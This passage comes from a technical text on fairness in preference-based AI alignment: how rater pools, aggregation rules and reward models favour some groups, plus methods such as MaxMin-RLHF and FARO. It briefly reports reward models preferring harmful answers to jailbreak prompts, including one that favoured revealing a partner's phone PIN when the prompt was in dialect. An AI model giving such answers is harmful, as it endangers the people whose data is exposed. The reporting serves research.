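When $\Delta$ is near zero, a tired rater with $a = 0.5$ supplies a quarter as much information as a rested one with $a = 1$. A system that maximises information per question will therefore favour people with time to concentrate. But if the model estimates a separate $\Delta$ for each group, its estimates will be least certain for groups it has seldom asked, and active learning may favour those groups. The course text supports its argument with no measurements, so the size and direction of the effect in real systems remain open.

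*Stratified recruitment* sets a minimum number of judgments from each group. The developer can still choose the most informative questions within a group, but needs more judgments overall to reach the same average accuracy. Reweighting existing data requires no new judgments. If one group makes up 30 per cent of users but supplies only 100 of 1,000 comparisons, counting each of its comparisons three times, and each of the others about 0.78 times, raises its share of the total weight to 30 per cent. The weighted data are then about as precise as 692 equally weighted comparisons, by the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If two raters supplied all 100 comparisons, weighting triples their influence without adding the views of anyone else in the group. How much influence each group should have is a separate question, which depends on the rule for combining preferences.

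### AI models in place of raters

Developers can recruit fewer people by having a language model do some of the judging. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the developer writes a set of principles, and a model applies them to produce data for further training. An AI rater is cheap and doesn't tire, and outsiders can inspect its instructions if the company publishes them. But someone must still choose the principles. Chalkidis found that companies often don't make clear who does, and rarely say which aim comes first when two conflict.

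Using one model instead of many human raters also changes how errors combine. If 40 raters have independent leanings of typical size $s$, their average leaning is about $s/\sqrt{40}$, or $0.16s$. A single model's leaning stays at $s$ no matter how many comparisons it makes. Neither method removes a prejudice that all 40 raters share, and the model may have learned it from human text.

Several findings give reason for caution about AI raters, though none compares them with human raters group by group. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which of two answers better expressed a given value. On 120 human-labelled comparisons, it was right 85.8 per cent of the time about traditional and secular values, but only 78.3 per cent about self-expression and economic or physical security. They used the same judge to train and test models, which was reasonable for studying the effect of varied answers,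 but a developer who tested for fairness this way could not detect the judge's biases.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that seven reward models, which also stand in for human raters, consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others'. Prompting did not correct this. An AI rater might respond better to instructions, but a developer would have to test whether it does.

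An AI judge can be tested by comparing its choices with those of human raters, separately for each group. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to adjust AI judges to a wider range of people. Estimating an agreement rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 independent comparisons, so checking ten groups could take nearly 4,000. That is far fewer than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, but the developer still has to recruit people from all ten groups.

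## Combining conflicting preferences into one objective

Even a representative pool of raters will disagree, so a developer who trains one chatbot for everybody has to combine their preferences into a single set of rewards. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model does this automatically, in effect using a voting rule that the developer may never have deliberately chosen.

### How 60 per cent of raters get 98 per cent of the answers

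Suppose the raters of the museum answers split more evenly than before. Sixty per cent prefer answer A, the short one, and 40 per cent prefer answer B, which also explains where the step-free entrance is. The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405, and the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

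If the reference model gives both answers equally often, $\beta = 1$ again reproduces the raters' split, here 60 to 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A rise to $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so A appears 98 per cent of the time.

With no penalty, even the smallest majority determines every answer the model gives. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51 to 49 split, after which the model only ever gives the majority's answer. This also makes the outcome unstable. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if support for answer A slips from just above half to just below it, the policy switches from always giving A to always giving B.

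Xiao and colleagues call an extreme case that the reference model causes *preference collapse*. If the reference model gives A 99 per cent of the time, then under the formula the policy gives A 99.3 per cent of the time, even with $\beta = 1$. If the reference model gives B 99 per cent of the time, the policy gives A only 1.5 per cent of the time, although most raters prefer A. When the researchers drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the reference model often strongly favoured one answer. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

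Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. The policy maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$, and the optimum is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives 60 and 40 per cent regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In its pure form, the method made one model write gibberish, since most possible strings of text are meaningless. The researchers therefore applied it only to answers with a reasonably high probability under the reference model. The gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's then fell by 29 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for the other, compared with standard RLHF. They measured the gap against the reward model, so the method cannot correct a reward model that misrepresents the raters' preferences.

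Matching the raters' split also lowers overall satisfaction. If users have the same tastes as the raters, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent of them, while one that gives A 60 per cent of the time satisfies $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52 per cent. The minority gets its preferred answer 40 per cent of the time instead of never, but the majority gets its own only 60 per cent of the time instead of always.

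### How a third answer changes the winner

A third answer, C, is a page-long guide to access at the museum. The 60 per cent like short answers and rank the three answers A, B, C. The 40 per cent need step-free access and rank them B, C, A.

In one example, 60 per cent of raters prefer response A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent (the average of 40 and 100), and C wins 20 per cent. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives B about 95 per cent of the time. If the developer leaves out C, A gets the higher reward, although no rater has changed their mind. Including C raises B's reward relative to A's because all raters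 rank C below B, but only 60 per cent rank it below A.

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when there is *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is whether a rater needs step-free access. The proof assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally and that the reward model can give each response any reward.

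If the developer samples some pairs more than others, the winner can change again. In the museum example, A and B tie when the developer compares them with each other twice as often as it compares either one with C, and A wins when that ratio is higher. Developers often draw the responses from an existing model, so the responses that model tends to produce partly determine whose view prevails.

The same problem affects public rankings of chatbots. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that the leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. They prove that such rankings can depend heavily on which pairs of chatbots users compare.

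### Mild majorities and strongly affected minorities

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of raters get a benefit of 1 from A and 0.9 from B, because B's extra sentence is a slight nuisance to them. The other 40% get 0 from A, which leaves them stuck at the main steps, and 1 from B. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B, yet A wins a direct vote.

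Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly improves its answers for most students but may keep the others from affording college.

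More data of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters always choose the answer they prefer, no algorithm can correctly rank responses by average benefit in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. They also prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking is correct if, roughly speaking, opinions vary in the same way about every response. The museum answers don't meet that condition because opinions of A vary much more than opinions of B.

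When raters choose inconsistently, their choices can also show how strong their preferences are. Suppose each rater chooses A over B with probability $\sigma\big(k(u_A - u_B)\big)$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are that rater's benefits and $k$ measures how consistently people choose. With $k = 5$, the majority choose A only 62 per cent of the time because their gap is just 0.1, while the minority choose B more than 99 per cent of the time. A then wins only 38 per cent of all comparisons. But choices show the strength of a preference only if people with mild preferences often choose the other answer, and someone who slightly prefers short answers might still choose them every time.

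Developers could ask raters directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) does this by asking how much people would pay, since raters often struggle to put a number on an answer's quality. However, a given sum means more to a poor rater than to a rich one, so such data could favour the wealthy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response. A would have a wide range and B a narrow one, and a cautious developer could choose the response whose low scores are highest. The researchers tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. One version of the new model did so for 32 per cent using its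 average scores, but only 13 per cent using its low ones. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent either way, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

### Limits on every method

Gölz and colleagues measure how much users lose on average when a developer has only comparisons. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the trained policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. They assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1, that raters choose according to the formula with $k$ above, and that the number of raters is unlimited. (They call this constant $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.) If each rater makes one comparison and there are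 many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

With $k=5$ this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that a fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the rest get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Raters then split almost evenly on every comparison, because the minority's preference is ten times as strong but doesn't affect their choices ten times as much. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of the others, but the data don't show which answer is special.

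*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy, instead of maximizing a single reward. RLHF does worse. Without a constraint on how far the policy may move from the reference model, its distortion grows at least linearly in $k$ and at most quadratically. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two responses in the wrong order. The policy has to choose between those two because it must stay close to the reference model.

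These are worst cases, and a developer can avoid some of them by comparing responses that the reference model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that caps rewards, and focuses on the mismatch between the compared responses and the reference model's output. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the later one is more a refinement than a rebuttal.

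In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against two conditions from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists. They prove that Bradley–Terry training, and a wide class of similar methods, can violate both when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features such as length or politeness. Their counterexample has three responses that raters disagree about and a near-copy of each. Every rater prefers one of the near-copies to its original. But the two are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss, and the weights that best fit the larger disagreements do rank them wrongly.

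The failure to respect a unanimous preference comes from the limited form of the reward. A model that can give each response any reward ranks responses by Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences. Large reward models also learn their own features, so the proof applies to them only if those features stay fixed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) continues this line of work, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what must be given up to impose the two conditions anyway.

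### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward model with one for each group of raters. The developer chooses the number of groups. A program then assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Reinforcement learning then pursues

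$$\max_\pi \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model of group $g$. At each step, the program finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the policy to raise it.

In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, the figure fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the minority's tastes, a chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data beat the model it started from only 45 per cent of the time, and training on equal-sized groups raised this to 52 per cent. The chatbot trained for the worst-off group beat the starting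 model 60 per cent of the time by the minority's tastes and 57.5 per cent by the majority's, which was slightly better for the majority than ordinary training on either dataset. Real raters would probably be harder to sort into groups, and the program was given the number of groups in advance. The chatbot comparison used only 50 prompts.

A less obvious weakness of the method is that adding 10 to all of one group's rewards could change which group counts as worst off, even though it would not change that group's predicted choices. The developer therefore needs a common starting point, such as each group's average reward for the reference model's answers, and choosing it means judging how well off each group already is.

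*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. Let $\mathcal{L}_g$ be the DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons and $\mu_g$ the weight of that group. One version minimises

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g \mathcal{L}_g + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g.$$

With $\chi = 0$ this is the ordinary weighted average, and with $\chi = 1$ only the group with the highest loss counts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, not how badly it serves the group. If members of one group disagree among themselves, their loss stays high whatever the developer does, and training may focus less on a group it could help.

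*APPA* (2026) criticises both methods for updating the model for one group at a time and ignoring what the others could contribute. Its own method gives every group some weight at each step and adjusts the weights during training. The paper reports gains on average and for the worst-off group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also recommends keeping groups' preferences separate while the reward model learns. Its evidence comes from controlled data, and it did not measure the effect in a deployed chatbot.

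A developer who has separate rewards can give users in different groups different answers, which is a step towards personalisation. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, including overlapping ones such as women and people who work from home. For each group, the policy approaches the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues showed to be possible. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but rises sharply if any group is very small.

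They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion, which is how far the worst-served of six groups fell short of the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. It was 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Nash learning, which trained on the whole population, raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did. Coffee is a simple case, and the method needs to know each user's groups both in training and in use.

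### Choosing a voting rule openly

Developers can also choose a voting rule for its known properties. Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Their version considers only the responses that a linear reward could rank first and puts the one with the most wins at the top. It then fills each later place in the same way. The rule never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers, and it satisfies both of their conditions. Their work on it is theoretical, and they did not train a chatbot with it.

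Kim and colleagues want each answer to appear roughly in proportion to the share of raters whose favourite it is. The simplest way would be to pick a rater at random and give that person's favourite, but comparisons do not always reveal favourites. If half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first case and A is nobody's favourite in the second, yet the comparisons are identical. The method therefore works out which shares of favourites are compatible with the data, and builds a policy that gives every answer at least some fraction of its share.

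In the museum example, the share of people who favour each answer can be worked out from the data. The share whose favourite is A cannot exceed A's lowest winning percentage, 60. The same reasoning limits B to 40 per cent and C to zero. Since the shares must total 100 per cent, these limits are the true shares. The table compares the rules on this example, using the benefits given earlier for A and B. The results hold if raters always choose the answer they prefer and there is no penalty for departing from the reference model. The last row also requires that the developer know the benefits.

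| Rule | Answers given | Average benefit | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs compared equally | Always B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bradley–Terry, only A and B compared | Always A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nash learning | Always A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Proportional to favourites | A 60%, B 40% | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Best for the worst-off group | A 9%, B 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

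Nash learning has the best guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' analysis, but in this example it does as badly as any rule. The guarantee depends on raters being somewhat inconsistent and disappears when they are fully consistent. With $k=5$, Nash learning would choose B. The Borda count does well here only because the developer happened to include C.

### Who defines the groups, and how much power they get

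Rules that protect groups depend on how the groups are defined. Sorting raters by their choices requires several comparisons from each person and may miss the groups the rules are meant to protect. If wheelchair users are 4 per cent of raters, a program that sorts raters into two groups might put them with everyone else who likes detailed answers. Naming groups in advance avoids this problem but gives no protection to groups that nobody thought to name.

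Maximising the benefit of the worst-off group can also give a small group something close to a veto. Suppose 1 per cent of raters want every answer in verse. They get a benefit of 0.2 from verse and 0.1 from prose, while everyone else gets 0.9 from prose and nothing from verse. The policy that does most for the worst-off group writes verse 80 per cent of the time. This raises the small group's benefit from 0.1 to 0.18 and cuts everyone else's from 0.9 to 0.18. A mixed objective like the one with $\chi$ can limit such losses. A developer could also compare each group's benefit with the most that any policy could give it, as Brodkey and colleagues do, so that a hard-to-please group does not automatically come first.

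Raters may also misreport their preferences to get their way. In the museum example with all three answers, supporters of A can help it by pretending to prefer C to B. If more than a third of them do this, A overtakes B. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one approximately strategyproof proposal, which takes a median of estimated rewards. Exaggerated reports barely move a median, but neither do sincere reports from a strongly affected minority. Kim and colleagues instead limit the damage, so that only a group that includes every rater can secure its favourite answer every time.

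Paid raters usually have little reason to lie, but users in an organised campaign might. A small pool of raters is also easier to influence, especially if a few people supply much of the data, as they did for WebGPT.

Sometimes the majority is right. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the correct answer to a factual question, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, whereas a proportional rule would give the wrong answer in 40 per cent of cases. Brodkey and colleagues found a similar effect when they used an AI model to rate six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. Choosing at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning, partly because it picked a false one a third of the time.

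The majority can also be wrong, as it was about the deaf waiter's reference letter. The developer cannot distinguish these cases using only the comparisons, because a 60 to 40 split looks the same whether the raters disagree about a fact, a matter of taste or harm to someone else. The developer has to sort the prompts by other means before deciding which to put to a vote.

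## What reward models learn about groups

Researchers can test a reward model for bias before anyone uses it to train a chatbot. They usually give it two texts that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the writer's gender or dialect, and compare the rewards.

### Identical answers with different openings

Kumar and colleagues placed "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before identical answers. They also tested statements about race, such as "I am black". Much of the training data for their reward models came from Reddit, where upvotes on comments were used in place of raters' judgments.

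They used two measures. For the first, they made two copies of an answer and put the sentence $p_1$ before one and $p_2$ before the other. If the copy with $p_1$ gets the higher reward for a share $w$ of the answers, the *winrate deviation* is

$$\omega = w - 0.5.$$

It is zero if the sentences make no difference on average. The second measure uses pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Let $\text{acc}(p_1,p_2)$ be how often the reward model agrees with people when $p_1$ precedes the better answer and $p_2$ the worse one, and let $\varnothing$ mean that nothing is added. The *accuracy deviation* is

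$$\alpha = \text{acc}(p_1,p_2) - \text{acc}(\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

One reward model, built on Meta's Llama 2 and trained on data from a legal-advice forum, matched people's preferences 79 per cent of the time on unaltered answers. It was also given copies of the same answer that differed only in an added opening sentence. It scored the copy with "I am a woman" above the one with "I am a man" in 90 per cent of cases, and above the copy with no added sentence in 99 per cent. It scored "I am black" above "I am white" in 79 per cent.

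These win rates show that the bias is consistent, but they are a poor measure of its size, because even a tiny bonus for one sentence decides every comparison between otherwise identical answers. The accuracy deviation is a better measure, because a bonus can change the result only if it exceeds the better answer's lead. Accuracy fell by 9 points when "I am a man" came before the better answer and "I am a woman" came before the worse one. It fell by 18 points when "I am a woman" came before the worse answer and the better one had no added sentence.

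The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit comments consistently favoured women and tended to favour Black writers, the reverse of the prejudice that most audits look for. They also scored answers higher when they opened with any of the tested statements about race or gender, perhaps because a personal opening on an advice forum suggests first-hand experience. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers generally scored answers higher without a gender statement, and rated "I am white" above "I am black".

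The added sentences describe whoever wrote the answer, and a chatbot rarely claims to be a woman, so a bias about the user is more likely to matter in practice. Demir and colleagues kept the answers fixed, changed the prompt, and found that a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave higher rewards when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a similar problem in reward models for pictures, where the race and gender of the people shown predicted the scores.

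### African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on dialect. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A program rewrote all three texts in African American English, first changing the grammar and then adjusting the spelling to match pronunciation.

All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one item, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed the PIN.

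The models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones when both were in African American English, which could mean worse service for people who write in the dialect. A fixed penalty for the dialect can't explain this result, because it would apply to both answers and cancel out when the model compared them.

Mire and colleagues tested for a penalty on the dialect itself by comparing the rewards for the same text in mainstream and African American English. All 17 models gave higher rewards to the mainstream version of the RewardBench answers. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets with a mainstream translation, six models gave higher rewards to mainstream English, nine gave higher rewards to African American English, and two showed no clear difference.

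The program's translations may partly explain the result. Speakers of the dialect rated texts produced by the spelling rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural, and a reward model may penalise odd text in any dialect. The tweets are more natural, but they have no prompt and don't much resemble the answers that reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting prompts and answers written by speakers of the dialect. Adding the same number of odd spellings to the mainstream texts would also help to distinguish a penalty for the dialect from a penalty for odd text.

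The reward models also preferred answers in standard English to prompts written in African American English, so they would discourage a chatbot from replying in the user's dialect. Some users may welcome that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

Developers can't avoid such biases simply by choosing the reward model with the best test score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared 24 models' scores on the RewardBench test with their tendency to avoid stereotypes. Models with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). Of the five leading models that the paper examined closely, four were least accurate at telling safe answers from unsafe ones when the topic was discrimination.

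### Whose opinions earn high rewards

On many questions, no answer is better than another, but a reward model may still match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. The usual way to measure this comes from an early study of language models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. For each question $q$, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, $D_M(q)$, with the shares of a group's members who chose them, $D_G(q)$. Agreement over a set of questions $Q$ is

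$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right),$$

where $N_q$ is the number of possible answers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the answers run from 1, "a great deal", to 4, "not at all", and half of a group chooses 1 and half chooses 2. To match the group, a model that always answers 1 would have to move half of its probability by one step, so $W=0.5$ and agreement is $1-0.5/3$, or 0.83. A model that always answers 4 scores 0.17.

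Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models that are now long out of date. The answers from OpenAI's davinci, which was trained only to continue text, matched those of liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773) about equally. Text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives. In general, the answers from models trained on feedback were relatively closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Agreement may have fallen for both groups partly because text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as more than 99 per cent on approval of Joe Biden.

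Elle applied the same method to the seven reward models mentioned earlier, using 493 of the questions. Reward models produce scores instead of probabilities, so Elle converted the reward $r(q,c)$ for each answer $c$ with

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

These reward models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, almost the opposite of the earlier result. The ranking of groups was also fairly similar across the models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

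The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of model, from different developers and with different training data. The method of measurement may also explain part of the difference. If a reward model gives the answers similar scores, Elle's formula produces nearly equal probabilities, which agree best with groups whose members are divided. Suppose one group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four answers, and another splits 70, 20, 10 and 0. A reward model that scores all four answers equally favours no opinion, yet its agreement is 0.83 with the first group and 0.63 with the second. Comparing each reward model with one that scores all answers equally would show how much of the apparent favouritism comes from this effect.

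Elle's formula is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. It gives the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that assigns every answer the same probability. Doubling all the rewards leaves their order unchanged but makes the policy's probabilities more extreme, just as halving $\beta$ would. Elle found that the overall level of agreement depended mainly on the choice of reward model. On the PRISM data, for example, agreement with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Some of that variation may reflect the scale of the rewards rather than the opinions they favour.

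### The base model or the raters

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, the *base model*, so its biases may come from the base model's training text or from people's comparisons. Researchers can separate the two by training different base models on the same comparisons and the same base model on different comparisons.

Kumar and colleagues asked seven base models which of two answers was better and found that the models' biases differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "white" to "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred "Hispanic" to "white". They then trained all seven as reward models on the same legal-advice data. The reward models had similar biases, which suggests that the comparisons in that data were the main source of those biases.

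*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that the broad values reward models favour vary with the language model they are built on. The researchers gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the rewards for many possible words. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high rewards to words about *agency*, or individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about *communion*, or relationships, such as "love" and "family". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about communion and none about agency, while those for the Llama group included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

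The developers of these ten models had used different data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed for the first third of training, but some of it remained after that. Changing the source of the comparisons had little effect on the gap, but using more of them reduced it, and about 100,000 seemed enough to remove most of it. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from the others after that much training. The word probabilities of the base Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast, so it existed before reward training.

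Both findings could be true if comparisons change only the tendencies they provide evidence about. A legal-advice forum has many comments with personal openings, but few comparisons between love and freedom. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The difference between agency and communion may matter for fairness between men and women. Psychologists have found that letters of recommendation describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. A reward model that overvalues communal or agentic words could change how a chatbot learns to write these letters, but the reward model study did not examine letters.

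### Swapping the openings in training

Kumar and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding to the training data. They made three versions of each comparison, put a randomly chosen pair of openings before the two answers in each version, and kept the original human choice. A random opening doesn't indicate which answer people preferred, so a reward model that gives a bonus to "I am a woman" predicts some choices less well, and training reduces the bonus.

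In tests with Llama 2, the method made accuracy depend much less on the openings it used, and the win rates for "I am a woman" against "I am a man" moved close to 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. Training with statements about race also reduced gender bias, though less than training with statements about gender did.

The method assumes that the opening never changes which answer people would prefer. If someone asks what giving birth feels like, "I am a woman" may be a good reason to trust an answer, but the training would teach the reward model to ignore it. A developer could avoid this by first sorting prompts according to whether the attribute matters. Dialect is harder to swap because it affects whole sentences, and automatic translations into African American English may train the reward model on text that no speaker of the dialect would write.

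### Adding fairness to the training objective

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, leave the comparisons unchanged and alter the training objective. Their method, FARO, needs a label for each comparison that gives its group, such as the gender of the person who made it. With $y^+$ again the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, define

$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) \mid \text{group } i\big].$$

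This is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the choices recorded for group $i$. One version, FARO-dp, allows these averages to differ by at most a chosen amount $\gamma$. For two groups, training solves

$$\min_r \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \;\; \mathcal{L}(r) + \lambda\,\big(|q_1 - q_2| - \gamma\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An expression of this form is called a *Lagrangian*, and $\lambda$ acts as a price on unfairness. While the gap exceeds $\gamma$, the program keeps raising $\lambda$, which makes it worthwhile to give up some accuracy to narrow the gap. Once the gap is smaller than $\gamma$, the price falls. With more groups, the program compares each one with a single reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. If every group is within $\gamma$ of the reference group, no two groups differ by more than $2\gamma$.

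Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness is small if each round of training is accurate, there are many rounds, and every group supplies enough data. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from that group. The proof assumes the training problem is convex, which roughly means it has no misleading local solutions. Neural network training is not convex, so the result is more a guide to what affects fairness than a guarantee for a real reward model.

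The "dp" in FARO-dp stands for demographic parity, but the method enforces something closer to equal opportunity. Classical demographic parity ignores the labels, whereas FARO-dp puts each pair in the order that a person chose, so a "positive" result means that the reward model ranks the pair as that person did. Equalising these results across groups makes the model match each group's choices to about the same degree.

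A reward model that agrees with its raters equally often across groups preserves any prejudice the raters share. It can satisfy FARO-dp and still reward the letter that warns about the deaf waiter.

Equal agreement can also require inaccurate rewards. Suppose men split 80 to 20 on the questions they judge, and women split 60 to 40 on theirs. A reward model that predicts both splits perfectly assigns an average probability of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ to the men's choices and $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ to the women's. The gap exists only because the women disagree more among themselves. To narrow it, the reward model has to exaggerate the women's majority preference, understate the men's, or both.

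The other two versions of FARO also depart from the classical definitions. The version named after equalized odds divides comparisons by whether the reward model ranks them correctly, while the classical criterion uses the true outcome. The version named after counterfactual fairness compares groups among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age, without the causal model that the classical definition requires.

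### What FARO achieved on BBQ

Choi and colleagues tested their method on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ, 2021), which contains 58,492 questions about stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The choices are the Muslim, the Christian and some form of "unknown". Without further information, "unknown" is correct. Another version adds that the Christian confessed, which makes "the Christian" correct. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model relies on a stereotype when it lacks evidence and whether it keeps to the stereotype despite evidence against it.

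The bias score uses the share of definite answers that follow the stereotype, as *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Let $n_s$ be the number of stereotyped answers and $n_o$ the number of opposite ones. For the questions without enough information, the score is
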